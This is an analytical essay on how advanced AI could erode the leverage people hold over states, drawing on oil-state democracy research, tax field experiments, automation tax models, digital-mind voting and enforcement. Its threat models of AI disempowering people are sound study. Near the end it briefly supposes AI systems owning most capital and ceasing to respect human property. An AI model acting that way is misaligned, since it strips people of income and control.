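AI could replace people in all these roles. Revenue would come from firms run by machines, automated forces would do the work of soldiers and police, and software would draft laws and decide cases. Nobody would have to plan this, because a state that kept people in these jobs might fall behind rivals that didn't. Deliberate influence would weaken as well, since workers who have been replaced can't strike. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could leave people unable to secure even basic necessities, and they know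 of no concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

### A condition that never varied

Kulveit and colleagues add that the protection people get from being needed is hard to appreciate because nobody has seen a society without it. This is also a statistical problem for anyone who relies on historical records, because the records include no such society for comparison.

Suppose x measures how much a state needs its people, from 0 to 1, and y measures how well it treats them, from 0 to 100. The usual estimate of the effect of x on y is the slope of the best-fitting line, where x̄ and ȳ are the averages:

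slope = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / Σ(x − x̄)²

If every state on record needs its citizens, x is 1 for all of them, so every x − x̄ is zero and the slope is 0/0, which is undefined. Suppose there are 200 such states and they score 60 on average. One theory is that all 60 points come from the state's need for its citizens, and another is that none do. Both fit the data equally well, but for a state that doesn't need its citizens, the first predicts a score of 0 and the second predicts 60. Adding 2,000 more states wouldn't help if x were 1 for all of them.

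Even a small variation in x helps a little. If some states had an x of 0.8 and scored 58, the slope would be 10, and a straight line would predict a score of 50 for a state that needs nobody. But the relationship may not be linear. Rulers might behave much as before until they could do without a loyal army, and then change abruptly. Data between 0.8 and 1 would not show this.

The same gap affects every policy in a historical baseline. Governments that tried public schooling wanted educated workers and soldiers. Even if it did good in nearly every one of those countries, that doesn't show what a ministry of education would do for children whose labour nobody expected to use.

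### Oil revenue and democracy

The closest thing to variation in how much states depend on their citizens comes from states that rely on oil income. Political scientists call them rentier states because much of their income is rent from a natural resource rather than tax on their citizens' work. In theory, a ruler with oil money can keep taxes low, pay for services and buy off opponents, so fewer people demand a say.

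In *What Have We Learned about the Resource Curse?*, Ross (2015) reviewed hundreds of studies of this and related claims and concluded that oil wealth tends to make authoritarian governments last longer. Since 1960, no country with more oil and gas income per person than Mexico had successfully moved from autocracy to democracy. He had earlier found that oil states and other states were equally likely to become democratic between 1960 and 1979, but that after 1979 the other states were almost three times as likely to do so.

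The main challenge came from Haber and Menaldo (2011), who objected in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* that comparisons between countries may reflect other differences, such as a long history of weak institutions, that make a country both dependent on oil and undemocratic. They therefore built datasets going back as far as 1800 and compared each country with itself over time. Among 53 countries that relied on natural resources, they found the predicted pattern in only eight. In 19, democracy and resource income rose together, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

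Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data and identified two problems. The first is a version of the unvarying condition. All 53 countries had resource wealth, and measuring its effect requires comparing them with countries that lacked it. The oil states among them became somewhat more democratic after the mid-1970s, but countries without oil democratised much more.

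The other problem was that oil's effects had changed. No country produced oil between 1800 and 1860, and as late as 1949 only four countries produced $100 worth per person a year. Until the 1970s, a handful of foreign companies took most of the profits. Then governments nationalised the industry or forced better contracts. By one estimate, their share of the profits rose from 50 per cent in the early 1960s to 98 per cent by 1974. The long dataset therefore mixed about 175 years in which governments mostly didn't receive the money with about 30 in which they did. Oil had appeared harmless to democracy, but when Andersen and Ross allowed its effect to change around 1980, they found it was clearly harmful.

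The longer record gave the worse answer here, which is a warning to anyone compiling a historical baseline. Oil wells looked much the same in 1960 and 1985, so a researcher who counted only barrels would have missed the change in who received the income. Andersen and Ross admit they can't prove that nationalisation was the cause, because they lack reliable data on when each country took control of its oil.

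Andersen and Ross found a moderate effect. They scored democracy from 0 to 100, and the average score was about 46. An extra $2,618 of oil income per person (one standard deviation) lowered a country's score over five years by 1 point if they dated the change to 1980, and by 4.7 points if they dated it to 1984. Among oil producers after 1984, oil explained about 3 per cent of the variation in democracy within countries. They think these figures are too low because the estimates include democracies, where other studies find no average effect. But the estimate grows almost fivefold when the cut-off moves by four years, so it is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

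Other evidence mostly points in the same direction. Ahmadov (2013), in *Oil, Democracy, and Context*, combined 246 estimates from 29 studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that was more than trivial but varied considerably between regions and institutions. *Oil discoveries and democracy* estimated that countries past their peak of oil discoveries were on average 8 per cent less democratic than they would have been without oil. *New evidence on the oil democracy nexus*, which covers 100 developing countries from 1935 to 2014, offers weaker support and finds that the apparent harm depends partly on which other factors researchers control for. Some political scientists attribute the whole pattern to the history of the Middle East and North Africa, where most of the richest oil autocracies are.

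Ross argues that bad government tends to reduce the amount of oil a country finds and extracts, because investors avoid badly governed countries. Rich democracies have about ten times as much foreign investment in mining per square kilometre as developing countries. If oil had no real effect on politics, we should therefore see less oil in troubled countries, not more.

### Experiments on asking people for tax

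Field experiments can isolate the effect of taxation, which studies of whole countries can't separate from everything else about an oil state. In 2015 the Congolese province of Kasaï Central lost a diamond-rich territory when the national government redrew provincial borders, and its revenue fell by 40 per cent. The governor responded with a campaign to collect a property tax that almost nobody had ever paid. In *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020), Weigel used the campaign to test whether people demand more from a government that tries to tax them.

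The provincial government randomly chose 253 of the 431 neighbourhoods in the city of Kananga for the first phase of the campaign. Collectors went from door to door, wrote a taxpayer number on each house and asked for the tax, which was about $2 for most owners, a typical household's daily income. In the other neighbourhoods, owners were supposed to pay at the tax ministry. Violence in early 2017 kept the survey team out of one district, which left 356 neighbourhoods and 2,913 surveyed owners.

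Only 11.6 per cent of owners in the chosen neighbourhoods paid, compared with 0.1 per cent elsewhere. But the share who attended a public meeting with officials, or delivered a written evaluation of the government to a box in the city centre, rose from roughly 16 to 21 per cent. The average participant gave up about a day's household income in time and transport. Weigel measured the difference an average of about eight months after the collectors' visits and found no sign that it was fading.

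Within the taxed neighbourhoods, people were more likely to participate if the collectors had registered them, but not if they had paid. Most comments at the meetings asked for better services or more say in return for paying in future, and one speaker asked why people should pay while the government did nothing about erosion. This looks like bargaining, but registration within those neighbourhoods wasn't random, so the evidence on motives is weaker than the main result. If people were bargaining, the important condition is that the state wants something they can refuse to give.

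*How Revenue and Information Shape Citizen Political Behavior* (Paler, 2012) reports a smaller test of the same idea with 1,863 people in 93 villages in Blora, a district on the Indonesian island of Java. People in the windfall group earned 10,000 rupiah (about $1) for taking part and kept it. A canvasser then laid out another 10,000 to represent the district's budget per person, and explained that 8,000 came from central government, natural resources and similar sources. People in the tax group earned 14,000 but had to pay 4,000 in tax, which went into the same model budget. Both groups therefore ended with the same income and saw a budget of the same size.

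Half of each group then learned that only about 30 per cent of the real budget went on programmes and services for citizens; the average guess had been 55 per cent. Finally, everyone received a postcard to return within a day, on which they could say either that they were satisfied with the district government or that it should do better.

| Outcome | Windfall group | Tax group |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted to learn more about the budget | 76% | 81% |
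| Returned the postcard | 79% | 78% |
| Complaints minus approvals, without spending information | 71 points | 77 points |
| Complaints minus approvals, with spending information | 78 points | 75 points |

The tax made people more curious about the budget. It also made them more critical, but only if they hadn't heard how the government spent the money. It had no effect on how many returned the postcard or on what other political action they said they would take. With so many outcomes, the 6-point difference in the third row could be luck, but the result on curiosity is firmer. *Keeping the Public Purse* (Paler 2013), the published article, stresses that people in the windfall group cared just as much about misused money once they knew about it. FORRT's entry on the article in a database of replications records that other researchers reran the analysis with Paler's data and code and reproduced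 seven of eight claims.

Paler's result is mildly encouraging for a society in which few people pay tax, because good information about public spending might keep people critical. But both experiments measured what citizens demanded, not whether the government gave them any of it, and the disempowerment argument is mainly about the government's response. People in Kananga could threaten not to pay a province that had just lost 40 per cent of its revenue. A ruler with a large income from machines could ignore the same complaints.

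### What oil states still need

Oil money reduces a ruler's need for taxpayers but does little to reduce the need for soldiers, officials and workers. Iran was one of the world's largest oil exporters when its revolution began. In late 1978 striking oil workers cut off most of the country's exports, and in February 1979 the army declared itself neutral, which brought down the government the Shah had left behind. Neither the strike nor the army's declaration could have happened if the oil fields and the army had been automated.

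Oil-rich rulers therefore spend a lot to keep armed men loyal. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes research that found that major oil discoveries help leaders stay in power in countries with weak political institutions, partly through lower taxes and higher military spending. So even the most extreme oil state is far from 0 on the scale from 0 to 1. The evidence on oil covers a small part of the change advanced AI could bring, and probably the less important part.

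The rest of the change could differ in kind as well as in scale. The Sussex researchers found that discoveries of minerals other than oil strengthened both the government and its opponents, because mining has more connections to the rest of the economy. Ross likewise reports that oil is the only resource consistently associated with less democracy. Income from machine labour might have effects like those of oil if the state or a few owners held the data centres, and like those of other minerals if ownership were widespread.

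### Objections to the disempowerment argument

Being needed has often done little to protect people. The plantations of the American South depended entirely on enslaved workers, and Qatar depends on migrant workers who cannot vote. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have done terrible things to people they relied on. They argue only that a system that fails to meet its people's basic needs eventually collapses if it runs on their labour, and might not if it runs on machines. This is a weaker claim, and easier to defend, than the claim that states treat people well because they need them.

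Historians also disagree about the bargain between rulers and taxpayers that the argument relies on. Weigel notes that Deborah Boucoyannis has challenged this account and stresses how much coercion taxation involves. If parliaments grew because strong kings could force powerful subjects to attend and pay, the need for revenue explains less about how representation began than Tilly's followers believe. Weigel's experiment can't settle this, and he declines to draw conclusions from it about early modern Europe.

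Established democracies are harder for Kulveit and colleagues to explain. If governments answered to voters mainly because they needed their taxes, oil should weaken democracies as well as prop up dictators. Some of the studies that Ross reviewed find that oil makes democracies more stable, some find no effect, and a few find that it helps rich democracies and harms poor ones. Norway already had strong institutions when it found oil, and it remains one of the most democratic countries in the world. Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that Guyana's huge recent discoveries haven't transformed its politics in the way the theory predicts. Elections, courts and habits seem able to hold a government to account for some time after it comes to need its taxpayers less. Kulveit and colleagues could reply that these governments still need human officials and soldiers, and that nobody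 knows how well the same institutions would work without them.

One part of society might also be able to correct another. If machines took people's wages, for example, voters could have the state tax the machines and share out the money. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem to people's relationship with the state. People would already have lost their economic influence over the state, and they would now depend on it for income just as its reasons to serve them were weakening. Influence between institutions can also do harm, as when tobacco companies used their profits to shape both laws and public attitudes for decades. And the same incentives to replace people would affect companies, governments and culture at once, so none of them could be relied on to correct the others.

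That reply shows only that correction could fail. People can vote now, and could use their votes to build protections while the state still needs its citizens. The oil studies support a limited version of the argument, that autocrats become harder to remove when they need their people less, but they don't show that a working democracy would decay.

### Powers that a governing AI might hand back

A governing AI with sound values would not need this pressure. It would look after people because it valued them, whether or not they paid tax, as parents look after children who earn nothing. The competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe would also be weaker in a society where one system had lasting authority. But a historical baseline contains many policies that give power to someone other than the AI.

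Handing powers to local governments is a common reform. In 2001 Indonesia gave its districts control of local health, education, water and infrastructure. By the time of Paler's research, districts received more than 40 per cent of public funds, and central transfers paid for more than 80 per cent of their spending on average. Voters elect the district heads, yet corruption and poor budgeting have been widespread. In Brazil, a study cited by Ross found that when federal transfers to a town rose by 10 per cent, corruption detected by random audits rose by 10 to 12 percentage points and the candidates for mayor were less educated.

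Those mayors still needed clerks, teachers and police officers from the town. A future mayor might run the town with AI systems and fund it with transfers from a rich central government. A quantilizer would probably give devolution a high probability, because governments have often chosen it, and a high score, because local officials know local conditions. Its historical data would not show that devolution had relied on mayors needing the people they governed.

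Recognising whoever holds a territory carries a similar risk. In 1923 William Howard Taft, the US chief justice, ruled as an arbitrator that a regime that had seized power in Costa Rica counted as its government because it had actually controlled the country. For much of the twentieth century, Britain recognised a new government if it held most of the territory, most of the people obeyed it and it seemed likely to last. This practice avoids long disputes about legitimacy. It was also tolerable for the inhabitants, because a ruler needed the cooperation of thousands of them to hold a country, so control was some evidence that they consented or at least acquiesced. A warlord with enough autonomous weapons could meet the same test without their cooperation. If a governing AI followed precedent and recognised him, it would be accepting his rule over people he did not need.

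Past officials often made concessions because a strike or a mutiny had left them little choice, and a model trained to imitate their decisions might learn to concede only under such pressure. If asked what those officials would do about protesters whose labour nobody needs, it could correctly predict that they would concede nothing. Making the model more accurate about past governments would therefore make it less protective of people in this situation.

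Some of these risks have plausible remedies. A governing AI could lend local rulers powers that it could take back, or require free elections and open accounts before recognising them. It could also pay public money to residents and let local governments tax it back, so that mayors had to ask residents for it. Shantayanan Devarajan and colleagues proposed a similar arrangement for oil states in 2011, and Paler's tax group experienced a small-scale version of it. Her results suggest that residents would watch the budget a little more closely. But mayors would have a reason to respond only if residents could refuse to pay, and a mayor with automated police could collect the tax even if they refused.

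## Economic and institutional models of abundant machine labour

A government can pay public money to residents and tax it back only if it can first raise the money, and most governments now raise much of it by taxing wages. That source could shrink if machines did most of the work. For four ordinary policies, simple models show what happens when a condition behind the policy fails. These policies are taxing wages, giving each person one vote and one share of public benefits, punishing offences that the police rarely detect, and consulting people before acting.

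### Taxing wages

Suppose a country's output is 100, of which 60 goes to workers as wages and 40 to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital. The labour share, the fraction of national income paid for human work, is 60 per cent. If the government takes 30 per cent of wages and 15 per cent of capital income, it raises 18 from wages and 6 from capital, a total of 24.

Machines then take over most of the work. Output rises to 400 and the labour share falls to 10 per cent, so wages come to 40 and capital income to 360. The same tax rates now raise 12 + 54 = 66. The government has almost three times as much money as before, but its revenue has fallen from 24 per cent of output to 16.5 per cent. With these rates:

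revenue as a share of output = 15% + (15% × labour share)

Every ten-point fall in the labour share therefore costs the government 1.5 per cent of output. To get back to 24 per cent, it would have to raise the tax on capital income from 15 to about 23 per cent.

Whether the government needs to depends on what people want from it. If they want the same public services as before, at the same prices, the government still needs only 24 and could cut every tax by almost two-thirds. Or it could use the extra revenue of 42 to help workers, whose wages after tax have fallen from 42 to 28. That revenue is three times their loss. But if people want public services to grow with the economy, the government needs 96 and is 30 short.

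*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) models a much smaller change of this kind for the European Union. In its main scenario, the share of tasks done by machines rises by 5 percentage points in private business and 2.5 in public services, and output grows by 12 per cent. If public services grow in line with demand, the government's deficit before interest payments widens by nearly 1 per cent of output. Almost all of the increase comes from the shift of income towards capital, which these countries tax more lightly than labour. If public services stay the same size, the deficit shrinks by 1.5 per cent of output. Services could grow by 7.3 per cent without widening the deficit, less than the 11.3 per cent people would want.

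Bastani and colleagues also found that the deficit depends on who owns the machines. If foreign investors supply all the new capital, the deficit widens even when services don't grow, because much of the new income leaves the country. Their model has no unemployment, and because its economy grows by 12 per cent, it is a poor guide to an economy that quadruples.

A labour share of 10 per cent is itself a strong assumption. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) argue in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* that the labour share collapses only if AI can do every task that production requires. If even a few essential tasks still need people, workers move into them, and those tasks limit growth in the rest of the economy. The people who can do them become scarce and well paid, and the labour share settles at a stable level in the long run. We can't use a tax model to predict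 which of these outcomes will occur.

### What could replace the tax on wages

A 23 per cent tax on capital income would not be unusual. The United States taxed company profits at 35 per cent until 2017, so a governing AI that based its policies on past ones would easily find a suitable rate.

Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend something else. They first show that higher taxes on wages can't fill the gap. If s is the labour share and ε measures how strongly people cut their work when the tax rises, then:

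highest possible wage-tax revenue as a share of output = s / (1 + εs)

If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46 per cent of output when the labour share is 60 per cent, and less than 10 per cent of output when the labour share is 10 per cent.

Korinek and Lockwood's main replacement is a tax on consumption. A steady consumption tax of 25 per cent has the same effect as a 20 per cent tax on all wages plus a one-time 20 per cent tax on existing wealth. It doesn't discourage saving, because people pay the same rate whether they spend now or later. A tax on the ordinary return to capital does discourage saving, which slows the building of new machines. They therefore treat it as a supplement for when evasion or administrative problems limit how much a consumption tax can raise.

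They calculate that the United States would need a consumption tax of about 37.5 per cent to replace all its present taxes. Hungary's 27 per cent value-added tax has long had the highest standard rate in the European Union. The tax that works best in this model is therefore outside the range of historical experience, while the less efficient tax on capital is well within it. A governing AI that stayed close to past policy would probably choose the capital tax and accept slower growth, which may be reasonable in exchange for using a familiar tax.

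Consumption taxes would fail too if AI systems came to own most capital and used the output for their own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood treat this as a harvesting problem, in which people decide how much of the AI's growing capital to take each year. In their simplest version, the best annual tax on that capital equals the rate at which people discount the future, or about 4 per cent. Suppose the AI starts the year with 100 units of capital and ends it with 120, after spending what it wants on itself. The government takes 4.8 for people to consume and leaves 115.2 to grow, so human consumption rises by about 15 per cent a year. Under another common assumption about how people value extra consumption, the best rate is about 11 per cent.

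Growiec and colleagues prefer taxes on capital from the start, or a scheme that gives everyone an equal share of capital that they cannot sell. In their account, AI software eventually becomes so plentiful that it earns almost nothing, and the income goes to the owners of the computers and robots that run it. A tax on the use of AI models would then raise very little. They disagree with Korinek and Lockwood largely because they study how each policy would affect inequality and deliberately leave open how people would change their saving, while Korinek and Lockwood object to capital taxes mainly because of the harm to saving. *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026) concludes instead that taxing AI becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider switching to manual jobs. A governing AI that asked economists for a replacement would therefore get several answers,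 because each is correct only under its own assumptions.

The historical record includes large changes to tax systems. *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* (Weinzierl, 2025) lists the modern income tax of the early twentieth century and the value-added taxes introduced later in the century among the responses to major economic shifts, and adds that such responses sometimes came late. These changes happened perhaps once in a generation, so a baseline that counts yearly budgets would make them look very unlikely even when one was due.

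### One vote and one payment per person

If each copy of a digital mind could vote, eleven million copies would outvote ten million people by 52 per cent to 48. If the original and every copy could each make one new copy an hour, there would be more than 16 million within a day, given enough computers to run them. If running one copy through an election cost $1,000, a majority would cost about $10 billion. If computing costs kept falling fourfold a year, the recent rate estimated by Genewein and colleagues, the same majority would cost about $10 million five years later.

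Benefits have the same problem. A $100 billion fund can pay ten million people $10,000 each, but once the copies qualify, each recipient gets less than $4,800. If the government kept the payment at $10,000, the cost would rise to $210 billion, and it would rise again with the next batch of copies.

Equal treatment has worked because people are roughly alike in ways that nobody needed to write into law. Each person has one body, takes about twenty years to grow up, and can use only a limited amount of resources. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that many moral intuitions and practices depend on facts about human nature that need not be true of digital minds. These minds could have far stronger claims to resources and influence than any human. For example, some might be much better than people at turning resources into well-being. If $1,000 did a thousand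 times as much good for a digital mind as for a person, an AI that scored policies by total well-being would give the digital minds everything.

Bostrom and colleagues describe some ways to keep whoever makes the most copies from winning elections. One is to make voting power hereditary. Today's voters and their existing children would have one vote each, and anyone who later created a new person would split their vote with that person. Eleven million copies of one voter would share a single vote. But the rule would also apply to births, so a couple and any three children they had later would eventually share two votes. Robin Hanson has suggested giving faster minds more voting power. That would stop people from gaining votes by running huge numbers of slow, cheap copies, but it would favour minds that can afford fast computers. For benefits, the law could require anyone who creates a mind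 to set aside enough money for its upkeep first.

Hereditary votes have poor historical analogies. Around 1900, several states in the American South exempted men from literacy tests if their forefathers had been able to vote, which in practice left the tests in place for Black citizens. An AI that imitated past officials might reject hereditary voting because it resembles these laws, or approve it because legislatures once passed them, but neither would be a good reason.

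The arithmetic doesn't show whether the copies should count as persons. A government can refuse them the vote without doing anything wrong if they have no moral status, but if they do, refusing would deny equal rights to most of the population. Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, say only that applying current human norms unchanged would not always be appropriate.

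### Laws written for partial enforcement

If a city fines drivers 100 for stopping in a bus lane and catches 2 per cent of them, each offence costs a driver 2 on average. If AI-run cameras caught everyone, the average cost would rise fiftyfold to 100 with no change in the law.

In Gary Becker's 1968 economic model of crime, people considering an offence weigh its benefit against the penalty multiplied by the chance of being caught. A government that finds policing expensive can therefore make up for rare detection with heavy fines. The penalties in old statutes partly reflect how hard offences were to detect, and a historical baseline would copy those penalties without that information.

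Too heavy a fine can do harm even if everyone obeys the law. Suppose a driver wants to stop briefly in the bus lane to let out a disabled passenger. The stop is worth 30 to the driver and costs the people on the buses 2. With the old level of detection, the driver stops and society gains 28. With complete detection, the driver doesn't stop and that gain is lost. A fine of 2 would restore the old incentive.

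Cutting penalties in proportion to improvements in detection makes no sense for murder, since nobody wants to preserve a murderer's old chance of escape. Some laws are loosely enforced because people tolerate the offence, and others because the police can't do any better, but the text of a law rarely shows which. A governing AI would have to decide what the old law was meant to achieve, as a court does when it tries to restore an earlier balance between police and suspects.

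Bostrom and colleagues note that advanced AI could also weaken the reasons for punishment. Prison would be less necessary if AI could rehabilitate offenders or prevent crimes by other means. A life sentence that is just when it means 40 years in prison may be unjust if medicine extends lives so much that it means 400.

The bus-lane figures are invented, and most drivers would stop offending once they knew about the cameras, so the total paid in fines would rise much less than fiftyfold. The calculation also omits the value of being able to break a bad law. Many countries used to punish sex between men, and the campaigns that ended those laws relied on people who had been breaking them for years.

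### Consulting and waiting

William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of Forethought argue that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. At ten times the usual pace, a two-year consultation would span twenty years of change, as if a commission on road traffic had started work in 1905 and reported in 1925.

The argument starts from how fast research effort is growing. The number of human researchers grows by about 4 per cent a year. In early 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that the research work AI systems could do was growing at least 25-fold a year, though from a low base. Once it matches all human research, even if its growth slowed to fivefold a year, the total would multiply by about ten million in a decade.

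Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because the easy discoveries come first and researchers duplicate one another's work. Allowing for both, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in ten years would take about 600 times as much research effort. They raise this to 10,000 times to allow for slow experiments and shortages of equipment, which still leaves a thousandfold margin.

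The most serious objection is that physical experiments take time. A drug trial that has to follow patients for five years takes five years however many researchers analyse it. Forethought replies that overall progress depends on the average field, not the slowest, that simulations can replace some experiments, and that abundant AI researchers would design the remaining ones far better. This reply is more convincing for mathematics and software than for medicine. Policies often have to be tested on society itself, which is slow, because nobody can simulate with much confidence how something like a pension reform will turn out.

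The faster pace would matter because people would still think and talk at the same speed. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare this to living through the changes of 1925–2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. If the Cuban missile crisis had run ten times faster, it would have lasted 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that the participants would probably have taken a much riskier course if they had had only 24 hours to decide.

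Suppose, for illustration, that 2 per cent of the provisions in a draft law go out of date with each year of ordinary change. After a normal two-year consultation, 4 per cent of the draft is obsolete. If change becomes ten times faster, the same consultation spans twenty years of ordinary change, and a third of the draft is obsolete by the end. To limit the loss to 4 per cent, the government would have to finish in 73 days, but citizens would still need as many hours to read the proposals and argue about them.

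A government could use AI to summarise proposals and collect opinions, consult people in advance about what to do in several possible situations, or try to slow the technology down. A governing AI that followed typical practice would instead open a two-year consultation, because governments have found that careful. By the end, the conditions it was consulting people about would no longer exist.

### Adjusting policies from any starting point

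People disagree about how high taxes should be and how harshly courts should punish. Bostrom and colleagues propose a method for changing old policies that avoids much of this disagreement. They call it a vector field approach, after maps that have an arrow at every point, such as wind charts. The method is used to work out which way policy should move from wherever a person thinks it should be today, without settling where that is.

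The method takes the weight X that someone gives to a goal under present conditions and looks for a simple function f such that the person should give the goal a weight of f(X) in the special circumstances that superintelligence would bring. The method would be useless if each political view needed its own function. The function might add the same amount to everyone's weight, or it might set a minimum. For example, a poor country achieves little more by spending 0.1 per cent of its income on foreign aid than by spending nothing, but the same share of an enormously rich country's income might be enough to end poverty everywhere. People with very different views on aid could therefore agree that the rich country must spend something.

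Three people might want the government to raise 15, 24 and 40 per cent of output in tax, respectively, while all preferring to tax wages at twice the rate of capital income. If the labour share of output falls from 60 to 10 per cent, each can keep the same wage tax rate and restore revenue by raising the tax rate on capital income.

| Preferred revenue, as a share of output | Tax on capital income before | Tax on capital income after |
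|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| 24% | 15% | 23.3% |
| 40% | 25% | 38.9% |

All three should multiply the tax rate by about 1.56, but they agree only because they all think of revenue as a share of output. Someone who only wants the government to keep providing what it provides now should cut taxes instead.

People who think digital minds are persons and people who think they are mere machines share a reason to stop voting power from growing as these minds are copied, though they would disagree about how. Bostrom and colleagues recommend only that societies coordinate the creation of new minds and plan for it early enough to protect their political systems.

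When detection becomes complete, nobody has a reason to raise the bus-lane fine, but how much to lower it, if at all, depends on its purpose. Someone who sees the fine purely as a deterrent should want to divide it by fifty, while someone who thinks offenders deserve to pay 100 should leave it unchanged.

Consultation is harder, because people value it for different reasons. If its purpose is to gather information, a superintelligent adviser might do that better without asking anyone. But if political participation is valuable in itself, it remains so even when it no longer improves decisions. Bostrom and colleagues want governments to be able either to decide quickly or to slow events down enough for ordinary deliberation. Slowing events down suits people who value participation for its own sake.

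The method could be combined with a historical baseline by starting from typical past policy and moving each policy in the direction of its arrow. This would account for some changed effects that simple copying misses. But Taylor's limit on hidden harm would then apply to a list of adjusted policies that no government has tried, and an arrow drawn in the wrong direction would make every policy on the list worse. The method also shows which way to change a policy more easily than how much to change it. The factor of 1.56, for example, assumes a labour share of 10 per cent, and at 40 per cent it would be only 1.33.

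### If the change is slow

In *AI as Normal Technology*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that society will have time for ordinary adjustments. *Lab vs. Life*, an essay on their argument, describes the stages they expect: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people and firms start using those products, and organisations and laws slowly adapt. They think the whole process takes decades.

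A slow change would make the tax problem easy to manage. If the labour share fell from 60 to 10 per cent over fifty years, tax revenue would fall each year by 0.15 per cent of output, which an ordinary budget can make up. If the same fall took five years, revenue would fall each year by 1.5 per cent of output, and legislators would have to rebuild the tax system within one or two terms of office.

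The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that generative AI reached nearly 53 per cent of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet, and that 88 per cent of organisations were using AI. But the journalist Derek Thompson, whose essay Narayanan and Kapoor discussed in May 2026, agreed with them that AI was changing the labour market slowly. He cited average economic growth, unemployment below 5 per cent, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* reports that, on net, only 4 per cent of firms expect to start using AI over the next three years.

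These findings are compatible because they measure different things. A firm counts as a user whether it has one employee drafting emails with a chatbot or has handed most of its work to machines. The figure for new users may be low partly because many firms have already started using AI. The unemployment rate doesn't count jobs that firms chose not to create. The slow view depends on how quickly firms are reorganising their work around AI, which none of these numbers measures.

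The stages could also get shorter if AI systems did product design and reorganising themselves. MacAskill and Moorhouse go further and expect an "industrial explosion". In the past, more machines always needed more people to run them, which limited growth. If robots could replace skilled workers, they could build the factories that make more robots.

Slow adoption would help more with some of the four policies than with others. It gives a government time to change its taxes, and the government largely controls how fast automatic fines spread. Slow adoption offers little protection against vote-copying, because one wealthy group could copy votes alone as soon as the law gave digital minds the vote. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar exception for deliberate misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to change. Even against misuse, they prefer to strengthen society's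 defences through normal lawmaking. They are wary of measures that restrict people on the basis of predicted harm, burden companies for what others might do, or bypass the legislature. But they admit that normal lawmaking in the United States is working badly, and warn that governments which neglect those defences may be forced into more drastic action.

### Policies that seem to carry over

Some old policies look safe to keep because the conditions that justify them would probably last. The supply of land would still be fixed if robots did all the work, so a tax on its unimproved value would still not reduce that supply. Pollution would still harm people who did not cause it, and taxing it would still discourage it. Korinek and Lockwood recommend both kinds of tax for today's economy and expect taxes on land and other fixed resources to become more useful as labour's share of income falls.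 Bans on torture and slavery protect people whether or not anyone needs their work, although courts would have to decide which digital minds the bans cover.

Value-added taxes also carry over as long as people buy most of what the economy produces. Carvalho's factory-owning family, whose robots grow its food and do its housework, would escape them because it buys almost nothing. The government could get around this by taxing robots when households buy them. Company taxes are less certain to carry over. Korinek and Lockwood think they could become the basis for taxing AI systems that own capital, since they already apply to legal entities that aren't human. But today's company taxes let firms deduct interest payments and the cost of worn-out equipment, which largely exempts the ordinary return on capital. A tax designed to capture the growth of AI capital would have to tax that return, so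 the government could keep the tax's name and offices but would have to change its rules.

In all these tax models, a government sets the rates and everyone else responds. Bastani and colleagues say they don't predict what governments will do, and Korinek and Lockwood assume a government that maximises human welfare. A real government that no longer depended on its citizens might collect 24 per cent of output and spend little of it on them. Growiec and colleagues also consider a future in which AI systems stop respecting human property. The AI systems would then decide people's incomes, and a 4 per cent tax on AI capital would have no effect unless someone could still make the owners pay.

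## Statistical records and the dispute over comparable cases

People usually judge what a government would do with its tax revenue by looking at what governments have done before. Political scientists have counted wars, coups and mass killings for decades, and the designers of a governing AI could use these counts to estimate how harmful governments have typically been. They would then have to decide whether any of those governments are comparable to an AI that governs a society transformed by superintelligence.

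### Wars, coups and mass killings

The standard list of wars is the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816* (2010). Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, analysed the project's data on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. On average, a new one began every 1.91 years. He calls the deadliest quarter, with at least 26,625 battle deaths each, large wars. Their frequency depends heavily on the period:

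| Period | Large wars | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Many people see the low rate since 1940 as a lasting change and call it the long peace. Clauset tested this by simulating histories in which nothing had changed, keeping the dates of the wars and drawing each war's size at random from the whole list. The chance of 64 years at least as peaceful as 1940–2003 was 62 per cent. The recent pattern would have to continue for about another century before anyone could confidently distinguish it from luck. He estimates that, if nothing has changed, the chance of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War is 43 per cent per century.

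*Decline of war or end of positive check?* (2020) finds that wars did not become more severe between 1816 and 2007, although the population grew strongly. A person's risk of dying in battle has therefore apparently fallen since 1945. Clauset warns that dividing by world population nearly always makes violence appear to decline, and that there is little evidence that wars grow in proportion to population. War can legitimately be measured with or without adjusting for population. A designer who cares about each person's risk would call recent government safer, but one who cares about how often states start catastrophic wars couldn't yet tell whether it is.

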